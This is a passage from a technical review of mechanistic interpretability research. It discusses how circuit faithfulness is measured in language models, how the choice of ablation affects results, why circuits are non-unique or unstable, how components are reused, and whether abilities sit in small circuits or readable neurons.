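Wang and colleagues added two criteria, completeness and minimality. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. They tested this by removing the same set of components $K$ from the circuit and the full model. The two should still perform alike, so $|m(\mathcal{C}\setminus K) - m(\mathcal{G}\setminus K)|$ should be small for every $K$ inside the circuit. A circuit with the Name Mover Heads but not their backups fails this test, because without the Name Movers it can no longer copy the name, while the full model loses only 5% of its logit difference.

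A minimal circuit has no superfluous parts. For each component $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other components such that removing both $v$ and $K$ gives a noticeably different result from removing $K$ alone. The test includes $K$ because a backup head may appear useless until the heads it backs up are removed. Neither criterion is practical to check in full, since even a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

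### What replaces the rest of the model

All these scores depend on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that define an ablation:

- how finely to divide the model,
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths,
- which replacement values to use,
- which token positions to change,
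- whether to destroy a signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one,
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

They then tested Wang and colleagues' circuit with different ablation methods. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. The median was well over 100% when edges were ablated at the token positions the circuit specifies, which is the method that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. Ablating at every token position gave lower scores. Using values from individual prompts instead of averages also lowered scores, but that difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher figure than averaging the logit differences first and then dividing. Some individual prompts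 scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also describes "S2 hacking", a known artefact of mean ablation on this task that can make the circuit outperform the full model.

The choice of replacement can change which circuit is correct. One of the compiled transformers on which ACDC did badly computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's. An edge from its input carries each token's position, which the model needs. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, while replacing it with zero breaks the computation. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit but searched with values from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the true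 circuit as to search for it, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

The same applies to GPT-2 small. If the rest of the model is replaced with zeros, the circuit has to include the components that determine that the next word should be a name. If it is replaced with averages over similar sentences, the averages already contain that information, so the circuit can leave those components out. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researcher reports which test was used.

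### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers can use faithfulness to choose between circuits only if it ranks them correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had the advantage of more components. They used four tasks in pretrained language models and ten in small models with known mechanisms.

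Each circuit received two scores. Its faithfulness $F$ was the negative KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, so higher is better. Its held-out behaviour $Q$ was the share of its answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full model's, including the full model's mistakes. On the Greater-Than task, which asks for a later year, $Q$ was instead the share of answers that gave a later year. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the higher $Q$ has the lower $F$.

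To test the score separately from the search, Geng and colleagues first made circuits by hand. They took a known circuit and swapped some of its components for others, from a single component up to 75% of them. When the replacement values came from other prompts, which is called resampling, $F$ misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four pretrained-model tasks. Using zeros instead raised the rate on Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is worse than choosing at random. In those misranked pairs, the circuit chosen by faithfulness had a $Q$ that was 25.5 percentage points lower on average. Zeros did better than averages when the published indirect-object circuit was compared with its edited versions, where $F$ misranked 3.9% of pairs with zeros and 33.9% with averages.

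Misranking was more common among circuits that discovery methods found. The table shows the misranking rate for pairs of circuits from the same method and task, pooled over the four pretrained-model tasks. The average loss of $Q$ in the misranked pairs is in brackets. Edge-SP is a version of Subnetwork Probing that learns a mask over edges.

| Method | Resampled values | Averages | Zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
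| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Other metrics did no better overall. With resampled values, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of these pairs and the difference in probability 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence.

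The losses in the resampling column are small. Each $Q$ comes from 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a gap of one point is three answers out of 300. The misranking rates include pairs with any gap, however small, so some reversals may be sampling noise. Others may arise because KL divergence compares whole distributions, while $Q$ depends only on the chosen answer. But noise cannot explain all the reversals, since among the edited circuits, 333 of the 2,879 pairs misranked under resampling differed by at least five points.

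Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to context distortion. A circuit's components still run during the test, but their inputs contain replaced signals and may be unlike any they receive in the intact model. A circuit can therefore score well because the replacements disrupt it little, even if it reproduces the model's normal behaviour less closely.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery experiment. Each pair differed by at least 0.5 points of $Q$ and was misranked on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the ablated connections to their values in the intact model. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections per pair, and counted a success only if a selection that corrected the ranking on the validation prompts also corrected it on the held-out prompts. This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings. In 60 cases,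 restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. These were typically the 17 groups that led into a single component.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to those misrankings. How much they contributed is less certain, because a search with 50 attempts could succeed partly by luck, even with the held-out check. Knowing how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one would help. Restoring signals also gives a circuit information it might not compute by itself, so Geng and colleagues present the result as a diagnosis rather than a better score.

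$Q$ is also measured under intervention, since the circuit produces its held-out answers while resampled values replace everything else. When $F$ uses zeros, a misranking therefore shows that two kinds of ablation give different results, and the design treats resampling as correct. A researcher who wants the circuit itself to work out that a name should come next could defend the zeros. This objection does not apply to the figures of 13.2% to 24.4%, where $F$ and $Q$ both use resampling. Even so, Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a high $Q$ does not prove that a circuit is the model's mechanism. Published circuits also vary widely in $Q$. The indirect-object circuit agreed with its model on 99% of answers, but one for Python docstrings agreed on only 34%.

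### Comparing a circuit with chance

A faithfulness of 0.85 has no natural pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the bare number with statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- *Equivalence.* On a random prompt, the circuit should beat the full model about half the time, within ten percentage points. A circuit that is consistently a little worse fails.
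- *Independence.* After the circuit is knocked out, the remaining model's performance should have no statistical relationship to the full model's performance on the same prompts.
- *Minimality.* Every edge should matter more than a useless one. To find out how much a useless edge matters, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges and record the change. They repeat this thousands of times and require each real edge to have a larger effect than 90% of these dummies.

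Six circuits were each put through three tests. The two from compiled transformers passed all three. A circuit for continuing a repeated sequence passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three. About 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, could be removed without reducing faithfulness.

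The same circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. For all four circuits that people had found in trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the same number of edges outside it. Shi and colleagues conclude that the circuits are far from random, though not ideal.

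The damage caused by knocking out a circuit does not by itself measure how much of the mechanism the circuit contains. In one test, replacing the indirect-object circuit's values with values from altered prompts did more damage than replacing the entire model's values in the same way. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than it seems. A circuit passes if the test finds no significant difference or dependence, which is more likely with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference or dependence.

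### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit in the same model may pass every test. To see how common this is, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) used networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed.

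They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. For each, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found 535.8 on average. In a series of networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer, the median number of circuit interpretations rose with size from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity for each task, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

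These toy networks have little in common with a language model. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, but that network is still very different from a transformer trained on text. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve the problem, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

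Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. They learned a mask over edges for the indirect-object task, then learned another with an added penalty for reusing the edges of the first:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

Here $R$ is the first circuit, $E$ is the set of all edges, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the chance of keeping edge $e$. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, compared with about 46 expected by chance. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Chen and colleagues then found 20 good circuits, and the set of edges common to all of them shrank as more were found. They also found a circuit of only three edges, and could still find good circuits after excluding any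 one of those edges.

They conclude that the model normally has many partly redundant mechanisms, which are more than backups that start working after damage. The experiment more firmly supports the narrower claim that accuracy, sparsity and the usual completeness check do not identify a unique circuit. Mask training can find a route that works under ablation but that the intact model hardly uses. Similarly, Subnetwork Probing made some progress even on networks without the ability.

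In the completeness check, Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept all the other edges. Accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. But the remaining edges included 1,193 of the 1,289 in the second circuit, which had scored perfectly on its own. Either the 96 edges shared by the two circuits are essential to the second, or the second works only when most of the model is removed. In the latter case, its perfect score would be an example of context distortion.

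### Finding the same circuit again

A discovery method may return different circuits when given different prompts. This problem is separate from non-uniqueness, which concerns the circuits that exist in a model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. An edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt, and researchers have only a few hundred prompts from which to estimate its average effect over all possible prompts.

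Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much the discovered circuit depends on the sample of prompts. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. They ran circuit discovery on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. If two circuits of 1,000 edges share 800, the index is 800/1,200, or 0.67. The experiments covered GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks. They also changed the wording of prompts, the kind of corruption, the way of averaging scores and the attribution method. Nearly all of these changes produced substantially different circuits.

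Faster approximations are only part of the cause. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the exact patching effect of an edge already varied widely between prompts, and EAP's estimates added more noise. The cutoff amplifies this variation, because a tiny change in an edge's score can move it in or out of the circuit.

Better estimates make circuits somewhat more consistent across prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, a variant of edge attribution. Across two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, CEAP circuits found with different prompts overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and were similarly faithful. The study analysed each sentence template separately, since different templates can activate different circuits.

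Another remedy is to leave out doubtful components. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats discovery on randomly thinned versions of the data and includes a component only if it appears often enough. This guarantees that small edits to the dataset will not change those decisions, and the resulting circuits varied little across random seeds. However, the experiments used image classifiers rather than language models, and a component that appears consistently may still be unimportant.

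Some circuits in language models are stable. Punzo and colleagues' animacy circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.8 and 1.0 across three seeds with different discovery prompts. Even unstable circuits can be more consistent than random ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the prompts, metric, ablation and other reasonable choices on one task in one model. The circuits scored 0.27 on its instability index, where lower is better, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

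When changing a model, the exact edges in a circuit may matter less than the intervention built from them. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits in Gemma 2 2B to build steering vectors, directions added to the model's activations to reduce toxic or sycophantic answers. When the researchers resampled the examples, the edge sets had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. But the steering vectors had cosine similarities of about 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, and reduced the unwanted behaviour by similar amounts. Averaging over many features removed most of the differences between the circuits. A repair that trains only selected rows does not average in this way, so its results may depend more on which rows the search returns.

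### What a faithful circuit still licenses

A faithful circuit supports the claim that its components are enough to produce most of the behaviour on similar prompts, when everything else is replaced in the same way. This is useful even if other circuits can do the same. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation needn't be unique as long as it predicts what the model will do or gives people a way to control it. Chen and colleagues still regard discovered circuits as meaningful and causally relevant, but they reject the inference that a circuit capable of producing a behaviour must be the mechanism the model uses.

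The tests are more convincing together because they detect different mistakes. If a circuit remains faithful both when activations outside it are replaced with resampled values and when they are set to zero, the result is less likely to depend on one artificial context. Comparing the circuit with random circuits of the same size shows whether its score is better than chance, and knocking it out shows whether the rest of the model can perform the task without it. A bootstrap shows which edges would still be found with a new sample of prompts. The spread of scores across prompts also matters, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average. Seth and colleagues built CircuitKIT to report several such checks together, because changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

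A circuit should still be tested by using it to predict what the intact model will do. When Wang and colleagues added an extra mention of Mary to the prompt, they ran the model without any ablation, so context distortion could not have caused the errors. Such predictions can also help researchers choose between rival circuits. If two circuits lead to different predictions about a new kind of prompt, the full model's answers will be evidence against at least one of them.

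## Whether abilities sit in small parts of a model

Picking the right name at the end of a sentence is a much narrower task than reasoning or recalling facts, so finding a circuit for it doesn't show that retraining a circuit can repair these broader abilities. For that to work, the ability has to depend mainly on a small part of the model, and on largely the same part from one prompt to the next. Otherwise, a correction that works on some failed examples is unlikely to help with others.

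### Circuits for facts and for logic

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits behind factual recall in GPT-2 and in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. On prompts such as "The official language of France is", they found relation heads, which attend to the words that identify the kind of fact needed, and mover heads, which carry information about the subject to the last token. The MLP blocks also add information. Circuits with less than 10% of the model's graph kept over 70% of its performance. The scoring was lenient, because a fact counted as recalled if the right word was among the ten most probable tokens.

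In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) studied a small logic problem. A typical prompt gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", says that A is true, B is false and D is true, and asks whether C is true. The model should begin its answer with the fact that settles the question, so the first word has to be "A". To choose it, the model must find the rule about C and check which of its conditions is true.

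Hong and colleagues found sparse circuits with four kinds of attention head in Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. Some heads locate the relevant rule, some move information about it to the end of the prompt, some process the facts, and some select the answer. The circuits were similar across the models but not identical. Gemma 2 27B is over 200 times the size of GPT-2 small, so sparse circuits are not limited to very small models. But the problem tested has a fixed form, and the answer requires only one rule.

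### The same heads in different tasks

If every task had its own circuit, a model would need a very large number of them. To test whether tasks share parts, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the circuits for the indirect-object task and Colored Objects, in which the prompt lists several things with their colours and then asks for the colour of one of them. In GPT-2 medium, the two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads.

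The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Merullo and colleagues noticed that some heads which suppress the wrong name on the indirect-object task did not suppress wrong colours. When they adjusted four heads in the middle layers so that the colour circuit behaved like the name circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is good evidence that the heads have a general function, something like ruling out wrong candidates, and that the researchers had identified it correctly.

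Reuse makes a model easier to understand, because what a researcher learns from one task carries over to others. It also means that a circuit named after one ability can serve others. Retraining a head on colour questions, for example, could change how the model handles names. Repairing a small circuit can therefore be risky if many other tasks depend on it.

### Models trained to have small circuits

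The most compact circuits come from models trained to be sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while keeping nearly all the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited nonzero activations to about one in four.

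A neuron in a sparse network receives input from only a few others, so it cannot easily spread one computation over hundreds of connections. To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they learned a mask that removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss below a fixed limit. They replaced the removed nodes with their average values. The sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models with a similar loss on ordinary text.

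In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP block detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The model can still do the task when only the few connections involved are kept, but fails when they are deleted.

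Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes a model worse at predicting text. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to read. They could only partly explain some more complicated behaviours, such as tracking a variable's type.

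The factor of 16 implies that the size of a circuit depends on how the model learned as well as on the task, because a sparse network can do these tasks with far fewer connections than a dense network of similar quality needs. Normal training puts no comparable pressure on a model to keep its computations compact.

### One circuit from two tasks

Discovery methods can also make an ability look more unified than it is. Rai and colleagues showed this with four tasks: indirect objects, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists what is in each of several boxes and ends with a question about one of them. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each only on tasks it did reasonably well.

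The first step was to run EAP-IG on each task alone and keep the top 5% of edges. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. By this measure, the two tasks use different mechanisms.

Next they ran the same procedure on an equal mixture of the two kinds of prompt. The resulting circuit was no larger, yet it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 15% had appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. The method had combined parts of two circuits, which could not be detected from the faithfulness scores. Other pairs of tasks, other models and two other scoring methods gave similar results, with 88% to 99% of a mixed circuit's edges coming from the separate circuits.

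Anyone could avoid this particular mixture by not combining sums with boxes. The harder problem is that a dataset for a single task may also be a mixture. Rai and colleagues therefore made 32 variants of their four tasks. The variants differed in complexity (two people or three), syntax (active or passive) or subject matter (names or single letters), while the rule that determines the answer stayed the same. They found a circuit $C_i$ for each variant $i$ from 600 prompts, then measured its shortfall on 200 test prompts from another variant $j$ of the same task:

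$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

Here $f$ is faithfulness and $D_j$ is the set of test prompts for variant $j$. They counted a failure to transfer if the shortfall was larger than expected from noise in the test prompts. They tested 136 pairs of variants across the three models.

| Task | Circuits transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
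| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits worked on both variants in just under a third of pairs. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. In the other three tasks, the circuits transferred both ways in 15 of 35 pairs, one way in 16 and neither way in 4.

Not all of the 86 one-way pairs show separate mechanisms. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for two did not work for three. The harder task may need everything the easier one needs, plus something more. Rai and colleagues accept this possibility and regard the seven pairs with no transfer as their strongest evidence.

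A circuit counts as failing on a variant whenever its shortfall exceeds the noise, so it can fail and still do fairly well there. The noise estimate comes from resampling the test prompts. It does not include the variation from using a different set of prompts to find the circuit, which Méloux and colleagues found to be large. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the particular prompts used to find the circuit.

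Random errors in circuit discovery are unlikely to explain all of the failures, because some failures vary systematically with the position of the item asked about. In Qwen, a circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened steadily as the positions moved further apart. The circuits also overlapped less, with a Jaccard index of 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth.

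Independent work also gives reason to expect several mechanisms here. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models retrieve such items in three interacting ways, whereas earlier circuit work had identified only one. One of the three relies on an item's place in the list and becomes unreliable for items in the middle.

Even pairs of circuits that transferred in neither direction overlapped considerably. Their median Jaccard index was 0.45, meaning that two circuits of equal size would share about 62% of their edges, compared with about 5% for two random circuits of that size. The overlap was almost the same for pairs that transferred one way (0.55) and pairs that transferred both ways (0.54). These results fit a large common core with different additional edges better than they fit a set of unrelated circuits. The reuse of heads that Merullo and colleagues found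 also fits a common core. The additional edges still matter for repair, because a circuit found on one kind of failure may lack the edges that produce another.

Rai and colleagues' remedy was to sort prompts by their edge scores before looking for circuits. This worked best where the differences between prompts were largest. It separated prompts from different tasks perfectly, and it largely separated the variants in all seven pairs with no transfer. In four of those seven pairs, the new circuits clearly divided the variants between them, compared with two pairs when the prompts were grouped at random. On the other 129 pairs, sorting by edge scores was not consistently better than random grouping. A researcher who does not already know which kinds of prompt to compare would probably miss the subtler mixtures.

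### Components that compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation similar to that of GPT-2 small's backup heads in a language model with 7 billion weights. When they ablated one attention layer while the model recalled a fact, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less.

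The model McGrath and colleagues studied compensated for removed layers even though it had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that the rest learns to work without them. Compensation can apparently develop in ordinary training, when no layers are removed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They also found compensation, but it was incomplete and varied widely between prompts. Part of the compensation came from rescaling. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, 1 of which comes from a particular head, and ablating that head makes the stream 5% smaller. The remaining 4 points become $4/0.95 \approx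 4.2$, so the model recovers about a fifth of the loss even though no other component has changed its output. They found that this effect could restore up to 30% of a head's direct contribution. Small groups of neurons accounted for some of the rest.

Compensation makes it harder to claim that an ability sits in a small part of a model, because if a behaviour survives the removal of a whole circuit, other parts of the model can also produce it. Likewise, removing the components that lead to a wrong answer may cause others to produce the same answer.

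### The argument that neurons are already readable

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can understand most neurons in modern language models directly. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. It attracted attention well beyond interpretability research in October 2026.

The usual view is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons and so uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders or transcoders to separate the concepts. Cammarata helped establish this view but now thinks it was mostly a mistake. He attributes the apparent polysemanticity to poor tools, flaws in early network designs, and a process he calls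 recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that has learned one thing goes on to learn related things. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

His main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can have positive or negative activations, and the two signs can have different meanings, so he counts them separately as "neuron poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

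Comparing 1.7% with 90% is misleading, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in his newsletter, thezvi. The 1.7% figure is for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 307,200 neurons. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata has since re-examined that model with newer tools and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Comparing 1.7% with 70% is fairer because both figures are for the same model. The sampling error on the 70% figure is about four percentage points either way.

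However, the criterion still changed. The 2023 project had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron and then tested how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activations. Deciding that a neuron has "one main job" is a looser judgement. Cammarata says that the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing, and that the number should only be a rough guide. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines, and whether to count this as one job or three is partly subjective.

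Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that even if researchers understand part of what a neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that they haven't missed anything, since neurons may do something different in combination.

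Some of the warmest praise for the essay came from people at OpenAI, one of whom thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Those talks are a reason to give more weight to the experiments than to the praise, though the praise could still be right.

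In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that passes each token through only some of its MLP neurons. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass, the model's loss on text rose by only 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's activations by the components that drive it and the components that use its output. Most neurons had either one such group or one that mattered far more than the others. They say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

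They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether it predicted the neuron's behavior, which partly answers the objection about loose definitions. A judge model given the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is easier to reject than text on a closely related subject. A stricter test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description. This recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what the strong activations do.

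### Why readable neurons don't imply small circuits

A model's recall of a fact can depend on many neurons even when those neurons have clear meanings. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

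One of their examples also shows that a neuron with a clear meaning can serve more than one ability. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" in response to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron belongs to the circuits for both of these unrelated facts, so retraining it to correct one could damage the other.

A circuit may also have only a few components that each do many things in other contexts. Gao and colleagues had to train special models to get circuits that were both small and made of simple parts.

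A circuit can be large even when most activations are dispensable. The 7.8% of activations that Tigges and colleagues kept were the strongest on each forward pass, and a different prompt can activate different neurons. The same share of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would be nearly 36,000 neurons at a single token. Arora and colleagues' circuit for subject–verb agreement in that model had only about 200.

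Much of this gap probably arises because the agreement circuit has to explain only why the model prefers one verb form to another. Anything that raises the logits of both forms equally, such as the knowledge that a verb should come next, cancels out when one logit is subtracted from the other, but the model still needs it to predict ordinary text. A small circuit that explains the preference between two words therefore does not include every component the model needs to write the right one.

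Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Cammarata, who now thinks of neurons less as nouns and more as control flow, so that the useful question is what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. If he is right, researchers who want to explain an ability will have to label each neuron and also work out which neurons affect which others on the relevant prompts.

### From narrow tasks to general abilities

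The evidence covers a wider range of models than of abilities.

| Ability | Study | Largest model | What the circuit had to produce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity binding, indirect objects, small sums | Rai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | one token |
| Factual recall | Yao and colleagues | TinyLlama, 1.1B | one token, among the top ten |
| True-or-false expressions | Bhaskar and colleagues | CodeLlama-13B | one token |
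| One-step propositional logic | Hong and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | mainly the first token of the answer |
| Simple choices in Python code | Gao and colleagues | sparse models with tens of millions of nonzero weights | one of two tokens |

For all of these tasks, a researcher can write hundreds of similar prompts with short, known answers. Starting with such tasks is sensible, but it selects for behaviour that a small circuit might explain. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, "arithmetic" means adding numbers when the numbers and their sum are each single tokens. A model may use a different circuit for long division, or for deciding what to add in a word problem.

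In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues use attribution graphs to study a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report that when the model writes a rhyming couplet, it activates features for possible rhyme words before it starts the second line. When they suppressed the feature for the planned word, the model ended the line with a different word. This shows that a few features can influence a word several tokens later. But the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and each graph explains one prompt, not an ability.

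None of these studies shows that a small circuit can write a complete multi-step solution in place of the full model. That would be a much harder test than predicting one token, because small differences from the full model accumulate. If a circuit chose the same token as the full model 99% of the time and the differences were independent, it would reproduce a 200-token solution exactly only about 13% of the time ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$). Many of the differences would be harmless changes of wording, but a wrong digit would carry into every later step.

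A long solution also requires reading the problem, choosing a method, recalling a formula, calculating and keeping track of earlier results. Each of these abilities might have a compact circuit, and the circuits might share many heads, but together they could still make up a large part of the model. The experiments so far support the narrower claim that models handle many simple, repeated operations with a small share of their connections, often reusing the same ones. They give no good estimate of how large a share "mathematical reasoning" would need, or whether that share would stay the same from one problem to the next.

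## How circuits account for errors

Almost all the circuits described so far were found using prompts that the model answers correctly, because researchers usually discard the rest. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) kept only the sums that the model got right, so that their circuit would contain only components responsible for correct answers. This makes an ability easier to explain, but it doesn't show why the model fails on other prompts. The circuit may have received bad input, had too little effect, or been outweighed by other components. Another possible explanation is that recurring errors have small circuits of their own, and Liu and colleagues base their repair method on this idea.

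A mechanism can fall short in three ways. It is faulty if some of its components push the model towards the wrong answer. It is incomplete if the model has the right components but they do too little, or act too late, on certain inputs. It is absent if nothing in the model could produce the right answer. Removing components can correct a faulty mechanism, and strengthening components may be enough for an incomplete one. If the mechanism is absent, training has to create it.

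### Components that favour the wrong answer

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models close brackets in Python code. For example, after "print(str(str(819", the model has to write three closing brackets. Each model has single tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so it only has to choose among four tokens. Every model was almost perfect when the answer was one or two brackets. On four brackets, all the GPT-2 models, of which there were four, scored 0% and Llama 2 7B scored 1%, while CodeLlama-7B scored 87%. Larger models were not always better. On three brackets, GPT-2 XL scored 0%, while the much smaller GPT-2 medium scored 93%.

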